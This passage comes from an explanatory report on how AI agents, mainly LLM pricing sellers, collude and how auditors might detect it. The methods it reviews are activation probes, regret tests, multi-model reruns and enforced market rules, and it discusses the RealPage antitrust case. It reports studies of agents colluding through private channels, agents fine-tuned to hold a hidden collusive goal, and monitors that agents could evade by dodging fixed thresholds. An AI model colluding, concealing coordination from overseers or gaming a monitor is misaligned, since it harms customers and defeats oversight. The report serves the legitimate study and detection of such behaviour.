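| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods that compare agents with one another find nothing when all four agents have the same high score, because no agent stands out. This would matter in a market where every seller is a copy of the same model. If all the copies had the same goal, only a comparison with other markets could reveal it.

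Researchers often measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a practical monitor, a more useful number is the share of colluding groups it catches when its threshold allows false alarms on, say, 1% of honest groups.

### Groups with instructions to collude

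Rose and colleagues trained their probes on committees of four agents that discussed a case and voted between two options. Each of the 50 scenarios, which ranged from medicine to military affairs, ran once with honest agents and once with two colluders. The colluders had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to steer the vote towards a particular option. On all four open models tested, the probes separated colluding committees from honest ones with an AUROC of 1.00. A probe trained on an arbitrary split of honest agents scored near chance, so ordinary differences between agents don't explain the result.

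The probes worked less well on new kinds of tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. AUROC stayed well above chance, but when false alarms were limited to 1%, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups running on Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers then tested agents that nobody had told to collude, in an environment designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug limited the length of their messages, so neither could send enough for the other to check the work properly. Some agents accepted the work anyway. By the researchers' count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds.

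Three of the five methods, including the highest score and the split between top and bottom, did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. A measure of how similar the two agents' activations were reached 0.64, and a classifier trained on both agents' complete activations reached 0.73. These two methods use the activations directly and not only the probe's scores, so they may have detected something other than what the probe had learned about collusion.

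It is also uncertain whether the agents had a collusive goal. An AI judge found that agents explicitly stated the coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and Rose and colleagues can't say whether the rest colluded deliberately or used poor judgement. If it was poor judgement, the methods that found no collusive goal were right.

Mohsin and Rahman got a similar result when they applied their own probe, without retraining it, to episodes that Shi and colleagues released. The probe's AUROC was 0.50, while a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2 rounds in 229, because Rose and colleagues generated new episodes and their judge read the agents' justifications and later reflections.

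### Instruction, goal and decision

In the committees of Rose and colleagues, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore have scored perfectly by detecting the instructions, regardless of whether the agent intended to follow them. For example, a detector that outputs 1 for any agent with a secret instruction and 0 for any other would have an AUROC of 1.00 at separating instructed colluders from uninstructed honest agents. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 if the honest agents had received the same instruction and refused it, because every agent would then score 1.

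Mohsin and Rahman distinguish an agent's instruction, goal and decision, which such an experiment does not separate. The instruction is text in the agent's context. The goal is a collusive aim that the agent holds, whether it comes from the instruction or from the model's weights. The decision is the choice to act on that goal, and they infer it from whether the agent agrees to the plan in private or votes for the colluders' option. A probe's success is evidence about one of the three only if the two groups being compared don't differ in the other two.

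| Groups compared | How the groups differ | What a high AUROC could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal and decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers with the same instruction | Goal, decision and a note about refusing | Any of the three |
| The same agents, with instructions and private messages removed afterwards | Only the messages they wrote | Traces of the goal or decision in those messages |
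| Agents with the same prompt that joined or refused | Decision | The decision |
| Agents with and without a goal trained into their weights | Weights, goal and decision | The goal, the decision or another effect of the training |

Every comparison has a weakness. The refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that the agent had decided not to take part, so a probe could simply detect that sentence. When agents choose freely, whatever made some of them join may also show up in their activations. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

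The committees had three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, and held four rounds of public discussion before voting. Agents attempted collusion in 1,000 episodes. Of the other 1,900 episodes, 300 contained refusers, and others gave agents a private channel and an honest reason to use it.

Every committee was scored before the vote, because the result can reveal whether it contains colluders. After the vote, a rule that flagged any committee in which someone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote the rule had no votes to check. The AUROC of two language models that judged the public discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they could no longer see the votes.

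### Agents that refused

A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it, and their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest agents with a private channel, but only 19% of agents without special instructions.

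In the original task, a classifier with no access to the model separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, using only message length, number of messages, speaking position and committee size. When it had to separate colluders from refusers, its AUROC fell to 0.542, close to chance. A method could therefore do fairly well at the original task without detecting agents' goals.

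The researchers then included refusers and the other honest groups in the training. The new probe, which they call the instruction-level probe, separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, but most of that success came from the instructions and private messages in the agents' context. The researchers deleted this text and ran the agents' messages through the model again, so that colluders and refusers had the same context as an honest agent and differed only in what they had written. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

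The drop was smaller elsewhere, to 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.77 with Qwen3-32B. Part of each drop may also have occurred because the probe was tested on contexts unlike any in its training. Another comparison avoids that problem by leaving the context unchanged and looking at committees where the colluders received the instruction but never acted on it. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe flagged 59% of these committees, compared with 90% of those where the colluders did act, so its output depended mostly but not entirely on the instruction.

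A probe like this could still be useful when an auditor can't see an agent's instructions, for instance after an attacker has secretly added one. It caught 86% of attempts, while the best method that used only the agents' public positions caught 5%. But in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the secret option in public before the vote, so the discussion often contained nothing to detect. The probe did better largely because it had indirect access to the instructions, which an auditor who can read the prompts already has.

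### Agents that chose for themselves

To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction but told them the choice was entirely theirs. By a loose standard, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. By a strict standard, which required both private agreement and a vote for the colluders' option, 674 joined. The researchers trained a decision probe on the strict joiners and the refusers. Both groups had received the instruction, so the probe could not tell them apart by detecting it.

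| Test (AUROC) | Instruction-level probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners against refusers, all with the same free choice | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Instructed colluders against instructed refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same colluders and refusers, with instructions and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal in their weights against agents with honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |

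The score of 0.73 is the best evidence that the activations contain something about the decision beyond the instruction. The researchers trained the probe on free choices, and it still separated colluders from refusers to some extent after they had removed the text about colluding. The score of 0.98 is harder to interpret, because an agent's private reply was still in its context when it wrote its public messages. A probe that detected an earlier promise to take part, and nothing more about the agent's aim, would still score well. The researchers found that the decision probe responded more to private agreement than to secret intent, and that its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly.

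The decision probe is also a weak monitor. It caught 19% of attempts when false alarms were limited to 1%. Training it on more kinds of honest agents raised this to 45%, but adding more joiners didn't help. Suppose one group in 1,000 colludes, and an auditor applies the better version to 100,000 groups. The probe would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

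### A goal without an instruction

Mohsin and Rahman came closest to testing a model with its own harmful goal. They trained some copies of the model on the replies of agents that had acted on instructions to collude, but left out the instructions. They trained other copies in the same way on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. They then gave every agent an honest prompt in ten scenarios that neither training set contained. In a pilot, the copies trained on colluders' replies voted for the unfair option 96% of the time, while the honestly trained and untrained copies never did.

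Both probes separated the agents with collusive training from the others, with AUROCs of 0.995 for the instruction-level probe and 0.928 for the decision probe. Neither probe had been trained on such agents. All the agents had the same prompts, so a probe that could detect only a written instruction would have failed.

The wording of the public messages explains part of this success, since a classifier that used only their words reached 0.807. But the instruction-level probe still reached 0.991, and the decision probe 0.891, on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the unfair option. Agents had sometimes already discussed the plan in private by then. On the 133 messages that also came before any private discussion of the plan, the instruction-level probe reached 0.970, while the decision probe fell to 0.668, a score that could be due to chance with so few messages.

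This is good evidence that the probes detect more than an instruction, but weaker evidence that they detect a goal. Training on colluders' replies also taught the model the colluders' way of writing, and the honest training can't rule out that the probes detect this style instead. The prompt also gave no motive, so the learned goal may have been closer to sabotage than to collusion for gain.

The probes' thresholds worked poorly in the new setting. With the threshold set on instructed agents, the instruction-level probe flagged every group with collusive training, but also 21% of groups with honest training and 28% of untrained groups. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but caught only 14% of the groups with collusive training. Even when a probe has a high AUROC, meaning that it ranks agents well, an auditor still has to know where to set the threshold.

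Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused and, to a lesser extent, the decision to act. When they removed the probe's direction (the pattern of activations that its weights pick out) from colluders' activations as they wrote, the share of attempts in which every colluder voted for the unfair option fell from 41% to 26%. Removing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The model therefore seems to use this pattern when it colludes, but the pattern isn't enough to cause collusion by itself.

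### When a probe finds nothing

Suppose an auditor finds high prices, runs a probe on the sellers and gets no alarm. The auditor might conclude that the sellers have no common goal and that the structure of the market must be responsible. How much the missing alarm supports this depends on how likely the probe was to detect a common goal if there was one. If the auditor first thought a common goal was 50% likely, and the probe raises false alarms on 1% of honest groups, the probability after no alarm is

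(1 − r) / (1 − r + 0.99),

where r is the share of groups with such a goal that the probe would flag.

| Probe and setting | r | Probability of a common goal after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level probe, instructed colluders | 86% | 12% |
| Decision probe, instructed colluders | 45% | 36% |
| Decision probe, goal trained into the weights | 14% | 46% |
| A probe that works no better than chance | 1% | 50% |

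Some of these probes score near 0.5 on collusion that develops without an instruction, which puts them close to the last row. If such a probe detected nothing, the auditor would learn nothing from it. Even a reliable probe would rule out only the kind of goal it can detect. Sellers without a common goal might still keep prices high out of habit or because each fears retaliation, and these are also facts about the agents.

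The company would also have to interpret an alarm. The alarm could come from an instruction, which the company could remove without retraining the model, or from a goal that the agent holds but won't act on. The instruction-level probe flagged 81% of the attempts in which at least one colluder did not vote for the secret option.

To train a probe to tell a seller aiming for a high joint price from one that fears retaliation, researchers would need examples that differ only in that respect. If the sellers aiming for a high joint price also charged more in the training examples, the probe might learn to detect high prices instead and flag any expensive market. Researchers could choose examples in which both kinds of seller charged the same price and saw the same information, then test whether the probe could still tell them apart after deleting the text that gave each seller its aim. They would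 also need access to the sellers' activations, which outsiders don't have for the closed models used in many of the experiments on pricing and conflict.

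## What an auditor would have to test

An audit can examine the model, the whole deployment, the group of agents or the rules they work under. Each explanation of a harmful outcome implies testing a different one of these.

| Suspected cause | What to audit | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' dispositions | The model | The same model in several markets |
| The interaction structure | The rules, and who can see what | Several models in the same market |
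| A combination of the two | Each deployment, in the group it will join | Every model in every market |
| A goal of the group | The group as a unit | The same group with its members' incentives changed |

An auditor who has seen only the harm doesn't know which row applies, and choosing one too early can determine the result of the audit. For example, a test of ten models in a single market can't show whether another market would have prevented the harm. Bichler and colleagues also warn against checking only the prompt and the model.

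### The benchmark and the first rerun

Before running any tests, the auditor decides what would count as harm. In the two-seller market with a competitive price of 1.47, harm might mean an average price above 1.55 over the last 100 rounds. The competitive price depends on costs and the number of sellers, so the auditor has to recalculate it for every market in the test. A team of agents that schedules meetings has no competitive price. For such teams, *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline the result that the team reaches in normal operation, without the suspected collusion.

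The auditor then reruns the agents from their logs with the same models, prompts, memory and tools. If high prices return in 19 of 20 reruns, these deployments in this market are enough to produce them. If high prices return in only two, the original outcome depended heavily on chance, and comparing single runs of different models would be misleading. The auditor can do this only if the companies kept their logs and can still run the same version of each model.

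### Three models in three markets

Suppose an auditor tests models A, B and C in three markets. In the open market, two sellers see each other's prices. In the hidden market, two sellers see only their own. In the crowded market, four sellers see all the prices. Every seller in a run uses the same model, and the auditor runs each of the nine combinations of model and market 20 times, for 180 runs in total. The auditor scores prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price in that market and 100 is the price a single owner would charge.

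Each cell below gives invented average scores for the open, hidden and crowded markets, in that order.

| Explanation supported | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something about model A | 60, 60, 60 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| The open market | 60, 10, 10 | 60, 10, 10 | 60, 10, 10 |
| Both, with effects that add up | 60, 35, 35 | 35, 10, 10 | 35, 10, 10 |
| Model A and the open market together | 60, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
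| Something all nine combinations share | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |

If every combination scores 60, the cause could be the prompt that all the sellers received, and the auditor should vary that next. If only model A overcharges, the reason may be its disposition or the similarity between its copies. If it still tries to raise prices when its rivals run on a different model, the reason is probably its disposition. Testing this by adding the three mixed pairs of models to each market would take another 180 runs.

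Twenty runs per combination can detect smaller differences between models than interactions between model and market. Suppose the scores within each combination have a standard deviation of 20 points. A gap of more than 12 points between two given averages out of the nine would then occur by chance about one time in 20. A model's average over all three markets rests on 60 runs, so a gap of about 7 points between two models would be equally rare by chance. An interaction effect compares four of the nine averages and would have to reach about 18 points to meet the same standard. To measure it as precisely as the difference between two models, the auditor would need six times as many runs. Finding no interaction in 180 runs is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

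The nine averages also don't show why model A overcharges. To find out, the auditor can give a single copy of the model the price record from a logged run, ask for its next price, and then repeat the question with changes to the record. In one version the rival has just cut its price, and in another the auditor tells the model that this is the last round. If the model keeps its price high to avoid retaliation, it should undercut the rival in the last round. If it is following a fixed habit, it should give the same price in every version. With four versions, three models and 20 repetitions, the test takes 240 decisions, fewer than one 300-round run with two sellers.

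The auditor can also read the models' written reasoning and run probes on their activations. Probes often miss a goal that nobody wrote into the prompt, so this evidence is better for suggesting further tests than for concluding that a model has no harmful goal.

### Auditing from sales records

A regulator often can't rerun the sellers and has only their records. From these it can still estimate each seller's regret (the extra profit from different prices), taking the rivals' prices as given. Let p_t be the price a seller charged in round t, and u_t(p) the profit that price p would have earned in that round. Over T rounds,

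external regret = max over p′ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(p′) − u_t(p_t)],

swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Here p′ is a single fixed price, and σ is a rule that can replace each price, wherever the seller used it, with a different one. The two guarantees in the earlier proof about which pricing programs compete are low external regret and low swap regret, which is the stronger.

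Suppose two shops sell identical goods that cost them nothing. One customer arrives each round and buys from the cheaper shop, or buys half from each if their prices are equal. Prices are whole dollars from 1 to 6. Both shops charge $6 in one round and $2 in the next two, then repeat the cycle.

| What one shop could have charged | Its profit over three rounds |
|---|---|
| What it did charge: 6, 2, 2 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
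| Always 6 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| Always 5 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| Always 4 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
| Always 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| 5 instead of 6, and otherwise 2 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |

No single price would have earned the shop more than the $5 it made every three rounds, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is $2 every three rounds, because it could have undercut its rival whenever both charged $6. Customers pay $3.33 on average, although competing shops could not keep a common price above $2. A regulator who tested only external regret would pass both shops.

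*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes requiring every pricing program to show low swap regret, which it calls calibrated regret. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) strengthens the case for this standard by proving that a seller can manipulate a common type of learning program into charging high prices while both sellers' external regret shrinks towards zero. The paper's audit would catch the manipulating seller because its swap regret would be high.

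Measuring regret can also catch a seller that the forced price cut misses. In the earlier example of high prices without threats, shop B set its prices at random and would not have retaliated against a cut. It earned 2.50 a round, but would have earned 8 by always charging 8, just below shop A's 9. Its regret was therefore at least 5.50 a round.

To estimate what other prices would have earned, the auditor needs a log of each price, the amount sold and the probabilities the program used to choose the price. Sales at rarely used prices count for more, so if a program charged $5 with a probability of one tenth, each sale at $5 counts ten times. The 2024 test therefore required a program to give every price some chance of being charged. The refined test drops this requirement, but the auditor must assume the worst about prices the seller never tried. If a seller never charged $5, for example,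 the auditor might have to assume that $5 would have sold as much as $4 did.

The test is weaker when the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, because a seller passes if any plausible cost makes its prices look competitive. In the detailed market from the pricing experiments, where a unit costs 1, a price of 1.80 would look competitive to an auditor who thought the cost could be 1.38. In simulations, Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learning sellers with high prices could pass when the range of costs the auditor considered plausible extended far enough above the true cost. The test also needs a lot of data, so it suits busy online markets better than firms that change prices once a month.

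A pass applies only to the recorded run. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program passes if the competitive one comes up. Reruns would expose the collusive one. But Hartline, Long and Zhang point out that simulated tests can miss the conditions in which a program colludes, and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a product may behave well only under test. An auditor with enough access should therefore use both reruns and live records.

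An auditor can get a correct result and still not know the cause. When the two shops in the first pricing example both charge the high price, each has a regret of 2, whether it wants a cartel, fears retaliation or stopped experimenting too early. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller with a poor program may fail the audit without colluding. They argue that this does little harm, because good programs are available and a firm seeking profit has no sensible reason to use a bad one.

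### When the agents are supposed to cooperate

Nakamura and colleagues use regret differently, because their agents work in teams on a common task, such as assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. They first measure how far the team falls short of its best possible result. They then calculate each agent's regret, which is how much it could have gained by acting differently, and compare a suspected coalition with everyone else. If each coalition member could have gained 1 point and each of the other agents 5, the coalition's advantage is 4. In a price cartel, by contrast, the colluders have high regret because they give up the profit from undercutting.

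In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in teams where two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared each team with one that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage was larger with the private channel for 11 models. A language model also scored the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and this score was at least one point higher for only two models. When the pair's prompts told them to maximise their own joint reward, each measure rose for 15 of the 19 models.

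The result without instructions is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise by chance for about half the models, and for 11 or more about one time in three. The figures are better evidence that an auditor should check both messages and actions, because the two measures were only weakly related across the models, and some agents planned to collude but did not act on the plan.

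The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so Nakamura and colleagues can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra messages. A second channel that everyone could read would help separate the two. The method also requires the auditor to know who belongs to the coalition. A group of ten agents has 45 possible pairs, and testing them all with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two even if nobody colluded.

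### What a successful remedy proves

The last step of the audit is to apply the proposed remedy and measure the outcome again. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) shows why the auditor should compare several remedies. In the study, two AI firms made two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The two firms could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product.

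The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion, and in another, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, a program monitored the market under public rules and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn relief by returning to competitive behaviour. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six combinations of models. The table gives the average collusion score, from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe division).

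| Firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Two different models (average of three pairs) | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe division occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the score in all six combinations, so its benefit didn't depend on one model. The ban may have helped with Grok and made matters worse with GPT-5 Mini, although with 15 runs each, differences of this size could be partly chance. In a different market, Keppo and colleagues' instruction against collusion brought GPT-5 Mini's prices down nearly to cost. An auditor therefore can't assume an instruction that worked in one market will work in another.

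Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that designing institutions may be a better approach to such harm than changing the agents' preferences. As a finding about remedies in this market, that is well supported. It doesn't follow that weak institutions caused the collusion, or that the firms' goals did not. Their own condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings a shop 2 more per round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty must cost at least 8. The formula works for any seller that responds to profit, whatever its reason for colluding. In the same way, a sprinkler can put out a fire without revealing what started it.

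The success of enforcement is evidence that the firms' behaviour can change with their circumstances. But the firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the notices, as well as the fines, may have changed their behaviour. Running the market with only the notices, and then with only the fines, would separate the two effects.

The monitor also fined firms for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The firms could therefore have learned to avoid those patterns without competing more, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for some of that. The price customers paid would be a more independent check.

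The monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, which suggests that the firms kept returning to market division. An auditor could test whether the rules changed the firms' disposition by lifting the rules halfway through a run. If market division came back, the rules would have only restrained the firms, and the market would need those rules for as long as it used those agents.

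### Whether measuring prices is enough

Keppo and colleagues defend a much simpler audit, measuring prices, which they consider the only feasible diagnosis at present. Customers suffer from high prices whatever produces them, and the firms themselves can't see how a language model arrives at a price. Regulators can't verify how human executives reason either, and judge their conduct instead.

Price measurements are enough to show that customers are paying too much, but an auditor needs more information to choose a remedy. For example, hiding rivals' prices helps when the sellers are language models, but probably not when they are simpler programs. Retraining one model would achieve little in a market where every model overcharges.

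The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a regulator might want to know either which change would lower the price or what the seller's goal is. Keppo and colleagues' experiments answer the first question, and are the basis for their advice to restrict data sharing and keep a variety of pricing algorithms in the market. They think nobody can yet answer the second. The seller's goal becomes important after the remedy, because a seller whose goal is a high joint price may start sending messages once it can't see its rivals' prices. A regulator who can't identify such a seller can still measure prices again later and check for messages.

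### Agreement and intent in law

American antitrust law applies a different test from either of these. Under current readings of the Sherman Act of 1890, firms are liable for collusion only if they made an agreement, according to Hartline, Long and Zhang. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

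One reason for this rule is that a remedy is hard to find. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. That is hard to demand of a human manager. A court could more easily order a company to remove rivals' prices from a program's input, so Breyer's objection has less force for AI sellers.

Two sellers that keep prices high only because each expects retaliation would probably not be liable under this rule, even if customers paid as much as they would to a cartel. Emails like those between the simulated vending machines would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. A court would still have to decide whether an agreement between two agents counts as an agreement between the companies that used them.

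The case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, avoided that problem because it concerned agreements between companies, so nobody had to show that the software intended anything. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the government's claims that competing landlords agreed to share confidential data through the software and use it to align their rents, and that they and RealPage knew it was designed for this. The government also alleged that the software had "guardrails" that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage ran.

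The remedies in the settlement change what the software can see and do:

- It generally may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- Nonpublic data for training must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases.
- Any limits on rent changes must treat increases and decreases alike, and each landlord must set them separately.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation.
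- An outside monitor serves for three years, and the government may inspect documents and interview employees.

RealPage paid no damages in this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 landlords, and in October 2026 a court approved settlements of those claims worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A separate case by the District of Columbia no longer has a trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

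A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the federal settlement a sham, because landlords can also fix prices using public data. An auditor could test this objection by generating recommended rents for the same buildings in three ways: with competitors' confidential data, with public data only, and with public data but a different program for each landlord. If rents fell only in the third case, the shared program would be the problem, and limiting the data would not solve it.

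Some regulators prefer to ban a practice without examining its effects in each case, as San Francisco did with algorithms that set rents. Hartline, Wang and Zhang object that such a ban also removes programs that make the market more competitive. A compulsory regret test would be a narrower rule of the same type, and a regulator could also investigate the seller's actual costs case by case.

### Access, cost and responsibility

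Usually no single company holds everything the full procedure needs. The developer has the model's weights and activations, each seller has its own prompt, memory and logs, and the marketplace has the rules and everyone's prices. Collecting all this in one place could let rivals learn one another's confidential plans, as landlords allegedly did through RealPage, so an independent auditor would have to hold the material and keep it from the sellers.

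Written records make auditing easier. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept a log that links every warning and fine to a published rule, and they note that this fits the emphasis in European Union regulation on traceability, documentation and managing risk throughout a system's life. They also cite policy research arguing that checks before deployment only partly address the risks from interacting agents. The same limit applies to a system card, the report a laboratory publishes about a new model. A laboratory can test its model with copies and with other models, but it can't know every prompt, rival and market the model will meet, so the sellers and the marketplace have to test those.

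The running costs depend mainly on the models. With 300 rounds per run, the 180 runs above need 144,000 pricing decisions. At the lowest price mentioned earlier for short messages, they would cost about $7. Runs with long price records or models that reason at length cost far more. Keppo and colleagues used over 2,000 hours of computing, and Nakamura and colleagues spent about $2,000.

Testing every combination of suspected causes soon becomes impractical, in both deployments and simulations. An auditor can run fewer tests by first changing all the suspected causes at once. If the harm disappears, the auditor restores them one at a time. Any cause that brings the harm back by itself is enough to produce it in that setting. This may reveal causes that the auditor would have missed by removing one at a time. If no single cause brings the harm back, the auditor can restore them in pairs.

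It is also hard to decide who is responsible when several firms' agents produce the harm together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that investigators can rarely trace coordination between AI agents to particular weights or training episodes, as they can trace a human cartel to particular people's decisions. Penalising an agent may also achieve little, because its owner can alter it slightly and release it as a new one. Penalising the company avoids this problem, but Idowu and colleagues worry that it may punish firms for behaviour they did not program.

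A duty that each firm can meet alone would reduce this unfairness. Under a regret test, a seller is responsible for failing to respond to its own market, whatever its rivals do, so the auditor doesn't have to divide the blame for the common price. The marketplace could be held separately responsible for rules it can change, such as showing every seller its rivals' prices. If model A overcharges only in the open market, either replacing the model or hiding the prices would prevent the harm. A regulator could then require whichever change costs less and does less damage to the rest of the market, without first deciding which company was more to blame.
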